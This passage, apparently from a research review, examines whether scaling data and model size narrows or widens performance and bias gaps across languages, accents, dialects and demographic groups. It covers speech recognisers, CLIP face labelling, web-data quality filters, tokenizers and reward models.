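Other multilingual tests show how much the answer depends on the task. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks in simulated phone apps such as email and calendars. The tasks were translated from English into ten languages. All seven did better in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points.

The researchers also tested four Qwen 3.5 models and concluded that the gap widens with size, but it follows overall score more closely than size. The English advantage was 8.1 points for the lowest-scoring model and 12.7 for the highest-scoring. In order of total parameters, from 27 billion to 397 billion, the gaps were 10.4, 8.1, 7.5 and 12.7 points.

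Whether the gap narrows also depends on how it is measured. The weakest of the four models completed about 18 per cent of tasks in English and 10 per cent in other languages, while the strongest completed about 32 and 19 per cent. The absolute gap grew from about 8 to about 13 percentage points, but the ratio of English to non-English success rates fell from about 1.8 to 1.7. Some of the gap comes from flaws in the test. For one agent, Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55 per cent of the gap to the agent's errors, 35 per cent to faulty translations and 10 per cent to faulty grading.

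Grammar is a more basic test. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested whether models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differed only in one word ending, across 101 languages. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Before any training to follow instructions, the largest model in each of six families averaged 98 per cent accuracy in the languages with the most text online and 65 per cent in those with the least.

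Training to follow instructions made the models worse at judging grammar, and scale reduced this damage by a larger proportion in the best-resourced languages than in the least-resourced. Chen and Jumelet measured the damage as the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the loss fell from 23.4 to 7.1 per cent in the best-resourced languages, and from 35.9 to 20.6 per cent in the least-resourced. The loss in the least-resourced languages therefore rose from about 1.5 times to almost 3 times that in the best-resourced.

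That comparison is uncertain because the loss in the least-resourced languages was only 12.0 per cent at 12 billion parameters and the margins of error are wide. These languages also include extinct ones such as Gothic, so their average is not a good measure of how living communities fare.

The gap between languages has narrowed most clearly in translation. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had more than 50 models translate English sentences into another language and back, and used other models to judge how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality rose with a language's share of the text in a large web crawl (the correlation with the logarithm of that share was 0.86), so languages with little text did much worse. But this gap has shrunk with successive model releases, perhaps partly because languages with more text have less room to improve.

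These comparisons are between model releases, which differ in much more than size. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, also tested only languages with a settled written standard. They left out Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards and two writing systems. Their results are good news for speakers of Kinyarwanda, which they tested, but provide little evidence about communities whose language has no agreed standard.

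*Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026), a smaller study of images and text, found a widening gap. It compares two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The researchers measured how closely the part of an image selected by a description in another language overlapped with the part selected by the English description. The difference in overlap between high- and low-resource languages was 0.114 with the smaller version and 0.143 with the larger one. Arabic and Chinese, which the researchers count as low-resource but which are common in CLIP's training data, gained from the larger model. The third low-resource language must therefore have fallen further behind, which is consistent with Held and colleagues' finding that well-represented varieties benefit more from scale.

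### Sixteen speech recognisers

Speech recognisers have grown much larger since Koenecke and colleagues tested the commercial systems of 2020. OpenAI, for instance, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the accent gap had shrunk over that time in *Connecting the Dots* (2026). They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, most of them recordings of people who speak English as a second language. In each dataset, they picked the accent with the highest average word error rate and compared it with mainstream US English or standard southern British English.

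Every dataset showed a substantial gap. The average gap across systems ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets, L2-Arctic and OpenSLR-83. In L2-Arctic, which has several second-language accents, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of about 10 points. In OpenSLR-83, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap shrank but then grew again with the most recent releases. The newest system had a gap of 9.2 points, about the same as the average for the whole period.

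The lack of a significant trend in the other six datasets is weak evidence that nothing changed. With 16 systems, a correlation must be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so the test could easily miss moderate progress. The lack of a trend is still strong evidence against steady, rapid progress.

The study also found absolute declines in accuracy from one release to the next, some of them large. Meta released its MMS system in 2023 to cover more than a thousand languages. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its word error rate was 65 points higher than that of the preceding system, a version of Whisper, on one list of short sentences and 45 points higher on another list. Results for US English also got worse at times, but by much less.

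Metzger and colleagues then averaged the declines across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. On the list with the 65-point decline, the average was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for US speakers. The selected accent had the larger average decline in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. Some of this follows from the method, because the researchers chose the accents with the highest error rates and high error rates can rise and fall more, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

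A more likely explanation is that developers rarely check. The developers' reports on these systems describe 61 evaluations on English datasets, and only 12 used a dataset designed with accents in mind. The reports on three systems, including MMS, had none. The MMS team used Common Voice, which includes some minority accents, but reported an average over the whole multilingual collection. A severe decline for one accent of English would hardly affect that average. Every team tested on US English, so a developer would notice if performance on it got worse.

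The study's 16 systems came from different teams and differed in size, design, training data and purpose, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if one team had simply added more recordings. MMS, for example, may have done badly on accented English because Meta was concentrating on other languages. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English (2026)* leaves open whether more data and larger models will remove the remaining gap for African American English, or whether particular features of its pronunciation and grammar will keep causing errors.

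### Fairer by ethnicity, less fair by accent

Ginjala and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of model size by comparing models within three families of speech recogniser. They measured fairness as the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest.

| Family and sizes | Ratio between ethnic groups | Ratio between accents |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, 244 million to 1.5 billion parameters | 4.04 → 3.13 | 3.23 → 5.34 |
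| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 to 1.7 billion | 3.68 → 3.03 | 2.72 → 1.82 |
| Granite-Speech, 2 to 8 billion | 2.53 → 2.28 | 3.30 → 3.74 |

In all three families, the larger model was fairer across ethnic groups, but only Qwen3-ASR also became fairer across accents. The ethnicity comparison uses recordings of Americans reading set sentences, while the accent comparison uses recordings of volunteers from several countries. A developer who tested only American speakers would have seen improvement in every family and missed the growing accent gaps in Whisper and Granite-Speech.

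Whisper's accent gap grew because of what happened with Indian-accented speech.

| Whisper model | Error rate, all speakers | Error rate, Indian accents | Inserted words | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.6% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 12.6% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Large-v3 | 11.0% | 19.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

The last two columns divide the error rate for Indian accents into words the models added and words they got wrong or left out. The largest model had the lowest rate of wrong or missing words of the three, but it added so many words that its total error rate was higher than the smallest model's. It repeated phrases and invented fluent text. In one recording, the speaker talked about growing "sea monkeys", and the model wrote "go and see what happens". Its rate of added words was below 1 per cent for American and Canadian accents.

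Results for one group got worse in absolute terms while the average improved, as measured on 511 recordings. Of the three Whisper models, the medium one worked best for Indian-accented speakers. Size may not be the only cause, since the largest Whisper model also receives sound split into 128 frequency bands instead of 80. The Qwen3-ASR results show that a larger model can avoid this problem. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the design of the component that processes the sound affects fairness more than the size of the language model attached to it.

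## What happened when image datasets grew?

Image models provide some of the most direct evidence on adding training data, because researchers have compared models of the same design trained on datasets of very different sizes. Two lines of research seem to conflict. In one, which Diaz and Madaio cite, researchers compared models trained on 400 million and 2 billion web images. In the largest model tested, more data made the label "criminal" far more common for Black and Latino men. In the other, researchers at Google DeepMind used up to 100 billion images and found that the extra data mainly helped with places and languages that are rare online.

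Both used models like CLIP, which have one network for images and another for text. Training adjusts the networks so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. Anyone can then use the model as a classifier by writing several captions and choosing the one whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

### Faces labelled as criminals

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people pictured had consented and chosen their own race and gender labels from a short list. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression against a white background.

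For each portrait, the model chose among eight captions of the form "a photo of a …", ending in human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. The researchers added "human being" and took the other seven from a test that OpenAI had run on the original CLIP. If c_j is the similarity between the image and caption j, the probability of that caption is

p_j = exp(100 × c_j) / Σ_k exp(100 × c_k)

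where the sum runs over all eight captions. Because of the factor of 100, a difference of only 0.01 in similarity makes one caption 2.7 times as probable as another. A small shift in the model can therefore change the winning label for many faces at once.

The 2023 study compared two versions of ViT-L-14, a model design with 428 million parameters. One version was trained on the dataset LAION-400M and the other on the larger LAION-2B.

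| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| All faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The test includes 93 Black men, so random variation in which faces were chosen might explain a change of about 10 points, but not 63.

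### Only three designs to compare

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 saved models. Many of these were versions of the same design, and two designs existed only for the smaller dataset, so they provide less evidence than 14 different designs would. Only three designs had versions for both datasets: ViT-L-14 and two smaller ones, ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32, with about 150 million parameters each.

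With the large design, the label "criminal" became more common for all eight combinations of race and gender, with increases ranging from 7 points for Asian women to 69 points for Latino men. With the smaller designs, it became less common for most groups. The table shows, in percentage points, how the labels changed for Black and White men when the larger dataset replaced the smaller one.

| Design and group | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
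|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14, Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| ViT-L-14, White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
| ViT-B-16, Black men | −31 | 0 | +31 |
| ViT-B-16, White men | −30 | −23 | +53 |
| ViT-B-32, Black men | −19 | +9 | +10 |
| ViT-B-32, White men | −33 | +19 | +13 |

With more training data, the large model mostly replaced one offensive label for Black men with another. The new label, "criminal", is arguably worse, but the version trained on less data had hardly ever labeled these men "human being" either. The share of images labeled "human being" fell most for White women, by 56 points.

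The gap between Black and White men also widened in two of the three designs. With ViT-L-14, "criminal" became more common for both groups, and the gap grew by about 9 points. With ViT-B-32, "criminal" became less common for both, but the gap grew by about 14 points because the drop was larger for White men.

The results for the smaller designs are less certain. For ViT-B-16, one chart in the paper shows "criminal" falling by 11 points for Black women and another shows it rising by nearly 10, apparently because the charts average different saved models.

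As the dataset grew, the criminal label became less common for Black and Latino men in two of the three designs. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, therefore went beyond the evidence when it announced the study with the claim that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals.

### What the test can show

The model has few reasonable options among the eight captions. The only inoffensive one is "a photo of a human being", which few people would use to caption a portrait. A front-facing portrait on a plain background may also look like a police photograph.

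The list of captions a model can choose from probably has a large effect on the results. OpenAI's original model gave an offensive label to about 87 per cent of the Chicago faces. In OpenAI's own test, which used other photographs and also offered captions naming race and gender, the figure for Black faces was about 14 per cent. *DataComp* (2023) repeated OpenAI's test with models trained on another web dataset and found that the rate of non-human labels was at most 0.1 per cent in any group. That rate was also close to zero in the tests on the Chicago faces.

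Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different captions, or even a synonym for "human being", could reverse their results. They still attribute the harm they measured to the size of the dataset, which is hard to establish because the models differed in other ways:

- LAION, the organisation that built the datasets, kept an image only if an earlier CLIP model rated it as similar enough to its caption. It lowered the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset.
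- The share of captions that an automated detector flagged as hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from 0.298 to 0.344 per cent. That is only about 46 more per 100,000, and nobody tested whether these captions affected the labels.
- Judging by the names of the saved models, the LAION-2B version of ViT-L-14 processed about 32 billion examples during training and the LAION-400M version about 13 billion.

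It is also unclear why the large and small designs moved in opposite directions. ViT-L-14 has more parameters and also divides images into smaller squares before processing them, so either difference could have contributed.

The studies show that a model trained on five times as much data can become much more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals while its benchmark score rises. They cannot show how often this happens, because they cover only one large model design and one pair of datasets.

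### Tracing associations back to the data

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such associations in the smaller dataset. They used software to find people in the images and label the apparent gender and race of 199.9 million of them. Human annotators agreed with each other only moderately well on race, and the software agreed with them about as well.

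About 42 per cent of the people were labelled as men and 35 per cent as women. White people made up about 28 per cent, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The software could not judge race for more than half of the people.

The researchers then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared in these images three times as often as expected from their share of the whole dataset, and Black people one and a half times as often. White people appeared 22 per cent less often than expected.

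To see whether models learn such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor". For each word, they measured how often the captioned images showed women rather than men, and how strongly a trained model associated the word with women. For the main list of words, a straight-line relationship with the share of women in the images explained 57 to 71 per cent of the word-to-word variation in a CLIP model's gender bias. It explained about 64 per cent in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had trained on similar data.

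This is good evidence that models pick up gender associations from the proportions in their data. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not White, so it does not explain why "criminal" became so common in ViT-L-14. The proportions in the data also do not predict that label in any simple way, since the LAION-2B version applied it to 61 per cent of White men too.

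Making the collection larger and more multilingual did not make the people in it demographically balanced either. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analysed 79,902 faces from the English and multilingual parts of LAION's largest dataset. In both parts, at least half of the faces were classified as White and most as male, and people aged 20 to 39 were over-represented. The multilingual part was slightly more racially diverse but also more male.

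### From 1 billion to 100 billion images

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers collected 100 billion pairs of images and text from the web, then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion, so all three datasets had the same mix of content. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language.

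The researchers trained models of three sizes on each dataset. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so a model using the smallest dataset went through it 100 times and a model using the largest went through it once. Models of the same size used the same computing power, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing repeated examples with new ones.

The table gives accuracy for the middle-sized model. The language tests ask the model to match images with captions.

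| Accuracy | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Western-centred benchmarks | 70.8% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| Guessing where household photographs came from | 36.4% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Recognising the objects in those photographs | 49.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Matching captions in high-resource languages | 44.5% | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| Matching captions in low-resource languages | 12.3% | 22.9% | 25.0% |

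The Western-centred benchmarks include ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with English captions. Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples raised the average score on these benchmarks by 0.7 points for this model and by less than 0.1 for the other two sizes. Accuracy at guessing where the household photographs in the Dollar Street collection came from rose by 3.7 to 5.8 points, depending on model size.

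That is a real gain, but guessing where a photograph was taken is an odd measure of how well a model serves the people who live there. A family in Burundi would probably care more about whether the model recognises their stove. The extra data made little difference on that kind of task. Accuracy on the objects in Dollar Street fell by 0.9 points for the middle-sized model and rose by 1.2 for the largest. Overall scores on the cultural tests rose mainly because the models got better at guessing locations.

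The benefit may also shrink in a finished product. When Wang and colleagues built the middle-sized model into PaliGemma, a system that writes text about images, the versions based on 1 billion and 100 billion examples had average scores within 0.3 points of each other across many tasks.

### Rare languages

For the middle-sized model, low-resource languages gained 2.1 points from the last tenfold increase, while high-resource languages gained 1.3. This narrowed the gap between them slightly, from 30.4 to 29.6 points, but the ratio of their error rates stayed at about 1.65.

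Results for individual languages suggest that the number of different examples matters a lot. Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, accounts for 0.036 per cent of the pages. That implies about 360,000 Telugu examples in the dataset of 1 billion and 36 million in the dataset of 100 billion. The middle-sized model's accuracy at finding the right Telugu caption for an image rose from 3.9 per cent with 1 billion examples to 23.3 per cent with 10 billion and 30.3 per cent with 100 billion.

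Māori makes up only 0.001 per cent of the pages, or about a million of the 100 billion examples in the largest dataset. Accuracy for Māori stayed below 1 per cent with all three datasets.

Wang and colleagues also tried raising the share of each of seven low-resource languages to 1 per cent of the training examples. With the largest dataset, this increased average accuracy in these languages from 25.0 to 29.9 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly elsewhere, by 0.3 points in high-resource languages and by 0.7 points on Western-centred benchmarks.

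Rebalancing the data improved accuracy in these languages more than collecting ten times as much of it. Accuracy was 28.0 per cent with 10 billion rebalanced examples and 25.0 per cent with 100 billion examples in their original proportions.

It could not make up for a severe shortage, though. When Māori examples made up 1 per cent of training, the model processed about a billion of them, but these were the same million or so repeated about a thousand times. Accuracy at finding the right image for a Māori caption rose only from 0.4 to 3.8 per cent.

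### What quality filters removed

Many developers use CLIP as a quality filter, keeping only images it rates as a good match for their captions. Wang and colleagues tested the effect by comparing three datasets of 5 billion pairs: a random sample of English pairs, a set selected by CLIP, and a set selected by a classifier they trained on their own web data.

| Accuracy | Random English sample | CLIP filter | Web-trained filter |
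|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Western-centred benchmarks | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Average of cultural diversity tests | 50.5% | 45.0% | 38.2% |
| Guessing where household photographs came from | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter gained 1.1 points on the Western-centred benchmarks and lost 5.5 on the cultural tests. The other filter did worse on both. A likely reason is that a filter can detect that a label fits an image only if it can identify what the image shows, so it may reject a correctly labelled photograph of an unfamiliar dish or festival. Text filters raise similar questions about whose writing counts as good.

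The harm again depended on the task. The web-trained filter slightly improved recognition of the objects in Dollar Street, from 50.6 to 52.9 per cent, but severely reduced the model's ability to identify where the photographs came from.

### Smaller gaps, unchanged stereotypes

Wang and colleagues report that scaling to 100 billion examples reduced differences in accuracy between groups. The reduction is clear for world regions but not for income groups. On a test of recognising everyday objects from six regions, the middle-sized model's gap between the best and worst regions shrank from 4.0 to 2.8 points. Its accuracy on images from Africa, the lowest-scoring region, rose from 91.8 to 93.5 per cent.

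For the smallest model, the gap shrank from 5.5 to 4.4 points, but mostly because accuracy fell slightly everywhere except Africa. In Dollar Street, the gap between the richest and poorest households stayed at about 30 points. The middle-sized model became 2 points less accurate for the poorest group, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

More data did not reduce stereotyped associations either. When asked to label random ImageNet pictures "Male" or "Female", the models chose "Male" about 85 per cent of the time, whether they were trained on 10 billion or 100 billion examples. In another test, the models chose between two occupations, such as secretary and manager, for photographs of men and women. The largest model's tendency to match occupations to gender did not decline with more data.

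### Why both results can be true

Whether a model recognises something rare depends mainly on how many different examples of it its training data contains, while the model's associations with a group depend more on proportions. Suppose that 1 in 10 million images shows a particular festival and that 70 per cent of images captioned "manager" show men. If a random collection grew from 1 billion to 100 billion images, the number of festival pictures would rise from about 100 to about 10,000, but about 70 per cent of the "manager" images would still show men.

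This fits Girrbach and colleagues' finding that proportions in the data predict much of a model's gender bias. It also fits the DeepMind results well. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so the number of Telugu captions grew a hundredfold while the proportions behind gender stereotypes stayed the same.

In the filtering experiment, removing data with the CLIP filter made the model worse at telling where photographs came from, but reduced its preference for "Male" from 81 to 64 per cent.

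Neither LAION dataset was a random sample of the other, so their mix of data could differ as well as their size. But the mix alone cannot explain the results, because the same change of dataset made "criminal" more common in one model design and less common in others. Model design and training must also have played a part.

The standard benchmarks missed a harm of scale in one study and a benefit in the other. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy rose slightly while a harmful label became far more common. In the DeepMind study, a developer who relied on ImageNet and COCO might have stopped at 10 billion examples, leaving Telugu speakers with a less accurate model.

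## Who decides which data and which outputs count as high quality?

Developers filter text as well as images, and they throw away most of what they collect. The makers of C4, a widely used English dataset, kept 156 billion of the 1.4 trillion English tokens in a web crawl, or 11 per cent. The contents of a large training set therefore depend on what its makers count as good text. Developers make a similar judgement later in training, when they use automated scores to decide which of a model's answers to reinforce. Researchers have tested how African American English fares at both stages and at several in between.

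### Lists of banned words

C4's makers dropped lines without final punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English. They also dropped every page containing a word from the list of mostly sexual terms that Bender and colleagues criticised. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter, and estimated each page's dialect with software trained on tweets and US census data.

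| Most likely variety | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only about 31 per cent of the removed pages belonged to clusters of mainly sexual material. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Still, the list often removed pages it was meant to remove. In a small sample of removed pages, only 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive.

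The figure of 42 per cent is uncertain because it depends on software that can misidentify the dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same software on C4, and their counts imply that the list removed 37 per cent of the pages classed as African American English. They then asked three speakers of the dialect, all with training in linguistics, to read some of the pages. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the pages that the software had given a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, but in only 23 per cent of those it had given 90 per cent or more. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

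The word list probably removed some real dialect writing too. A second program, which looks for grammar such as "he at home", found every feature it tracks less often in the version made with the word list. But nobody knows how much of the 42 per cent was written by people who speak the dialect.

### Classifiers that imitate Wikipedia

Other developers train a classifier to recognise good text. They give it examples they consider good and a random sample of web pages, and it learns to tell the two apart. It then scores new pages by how closely they resemble the good examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI took these examples from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

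Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about 1 point out of 100, as was a 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of the population.

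The effects add up, however. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60 per cent of adults have degrees, and another is in an entirely rural county, in an area where 20 per cent do and homes cost a quarter as much. The fitted model predicts a difference of about 11 points between them (6.9 + 2.4 + 2.0). But the model explains only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

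The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and were far more closely related to the assigned topic. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

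Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of writers in *AboutMe*. They extracted occupations, interests and locations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, then ran ten filters on other pages from the same sites. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of pages with a GPT-3-style classifier removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages and about 23 per cent of estate agents' pages. When they kept only the top 10 per cent, 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages remained.

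Filters meant to select English also removed some English pages. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as a page associated with northern Europe. Some of these pages listed product names or repeated their content in another language. Pages from Asia still got lower scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

Lucy and colleagues found that filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and that a country's GDP had no significant relation to its scores. Both results complicate the view that filters simply reward privilege. However, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Much of the effect came through subject matter, so people who wrote about houses or jewellery lost more pages than people who wrote about news or software.

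### Newer filters look for educational value

Many developers now use a language model to judge the quality of text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how researchers made FineWeb-Edu, one of the best-known recent datasets, from the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. They had a Llama 3 model rate web pages for educational value and trained a smaller classifier to predict the ratings. A minimum score of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, and a minimum of 2 left 5.4 trillion. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, lists FineWeb-Edu and another collection filtered by the same classifier among the models' training data.

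Deas and colleagues estimated how much African American English remained in 12 datasets, including these newer ones.

| Dataset | Documents classed as African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb. Some of the drop probably occurred because the filter for educational text also removed junk, such as lists of search terms, that the dialect software had misclassified.

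The researchers also tested 16 automated filters on web pages. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages classed as African American English than to pages classed as white mainstream English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. The result is suggestive, but some pages may have been misclassified. The software had rated the African American English pages at least 80 per cent likely to be in the dialect, and human readers of C4 had mostly disagreed with its ratings in that range. Length may also explain some of the difference, because these pages were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that shorter texts score lower.

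A further test used texts more reliably linked to African American English. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may limit the amount of natural African American English in training data more than the filters do.

Since C4, filtering has shifted from banned words to predicted educational value. The newer datasets still contain very little of the dialect, but the evidence that the newer filters cause this is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

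### Can developers filter at a lower cost to minorities?

The raw web is full of spam, repeated legal notices, pornography and abuse, and training on it wastes computing power. Better selection also partly explains why Patel and Han found newer datasets so much more efficient to train on. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) cites results in which a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU and two other tests of academic knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data.

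Speakers of a dialect can benefit from filtering too. Deas and colleagues' readers found features of African American English in some C4 texts, and judged that 51 per cent of these texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The readers also considered 29 per cent unsuitable for a model to produce, although they agreed very little on this question. The proportion was higher without the word list, so simply removing the filter could teach a model more caricatures.

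A filter can be too strict even by a developer's own standards. Gururangan and colleagues cite work by Gao showing that filtering aggressively with the GPT-3 classifier made models worse at other tasks. The usual tests are also a narrow guide to quality, because a model trained on text that resembles school material will naturally do well on exam questions, which contain hardly any dialect.

The experiments behind *SmolLM2* (2025), a small open language model, show that developers can combine two standards of quality without losing most of the benefit of either. Its developers trained test models on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, which has more conversational text. FineWeb-Edu led to better results on academic tests, and DCLM led to better results on two tests of common sense. A mixture with 60 per cent FineWeb-Edu nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the academic tests and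 matched DCLM on one of the common-sense tests. The mixture probably did little for African American English, which is rare in both datasets.

Developers can also judge pages on several criteria. The Romanian study describes a system that rates professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness separately. Whether this would help a dialect depends on the criteria, since an informal page could lose points for professionalism regardless of its content. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers in the choice of sources. Developers could also rank pages within each dialect and keep the best of each, but that would require much better dialect detection. None of these studies tested whether such changes improve a model's results for dialect speakers.

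### From text to tokens

A dialect text that passes filtering goes to a tokenizer, the program that splits it into tokens. Tokenizers give common spellings their own tokens and break up rarer ones, so "building" may be one token while "buildin'" becomes three. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang compared seven tokenizers on tweets in African American English and standard English versions of the same tweets. The dialect versions needed about seven more tokens per hundred words. Companies usually charge by the token, so the dialect versions cost slightly more to process.

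Longer sequences do not explain the whole disadvantage. Among Yang's program-generated dialect texts, the Appalachian, Chicano and African American versions had more tokens than the standard originals, while the Indian and Singaporean versions had fewer. Yet perplexity per token, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was about four times that of the originals for the Indian version and about five times for the Singaporean, compared with three times for the African American version.

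Yang tested more directly whether the accuracy gap arises because dialect words are split into more pieces, by making nine models process reasoning problems one character at a time. If splitting caused the gap, this change should have narrowed it. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant overall change. A simple classifier could still identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state with at least 86 per cent accuracy.

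The test shows that the way a tokenizer splits a trained model's input is not the main cause of the gap. It does not rule out an effect from tokenization during training, because all nine models learned from text split in the usual way. A model trained on single characters from the start might behave differently.

### Training signals that diverge

During training, each text produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its loss on that text. Yang measured how similar these gradients were for different versions of the same problem. A similarity of 1 means two texts would change the parameters in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The table gives averages over nine models.

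| Text compared with a standard English problem | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| A different problem in standard English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Rewriting a problem in African American English thus changed the gradient more than replacing it with a different problem in standard English. Yang concludes that models learn less easily from dialect text than from unrelated text in standard English. The measurements support only the narrower conclusion that these gradients depend more on a problem's wording than on its content. Dissimilar gradients are also a poor predictor of wrong answers, since alternating capitals changed the gradients even more than dialect did but reduced accuracy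 much less.

Still, the result helps explain why a dialect may need its own data. The similarity between the gradients is above zero, so a small training step on a standard English problem should also reduce the loss on its dialect version, but by less than if the gradients matched. This fits Rolf and colleagues' law. Yang didn't train any models, so we can't tell from the study how much dialect text would be enough.

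### Reward models

After pretraining, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers during reinforcement learning. Bias in the reward model can affect the finished product, separately from any disagreement among the people whose choices it learned from.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The study used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and checked how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12.

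Some of the errors concerned safety. When a prompt in standard English asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the same prompt was in dialect, without the word "is", the model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN. Another reward model scored answers to a question about where to have a sick dog put down. It gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer when the question was in standard English, but to a flat refusal when it was in dialect.

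All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to standard English answers, even when the prompt was in African American English. The average difference ranged from about a third to nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Training with these scores would steer a chatbot towards standard English whatever the user wrote. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Users who prefer standard English replies may still want the system to understand dialect.

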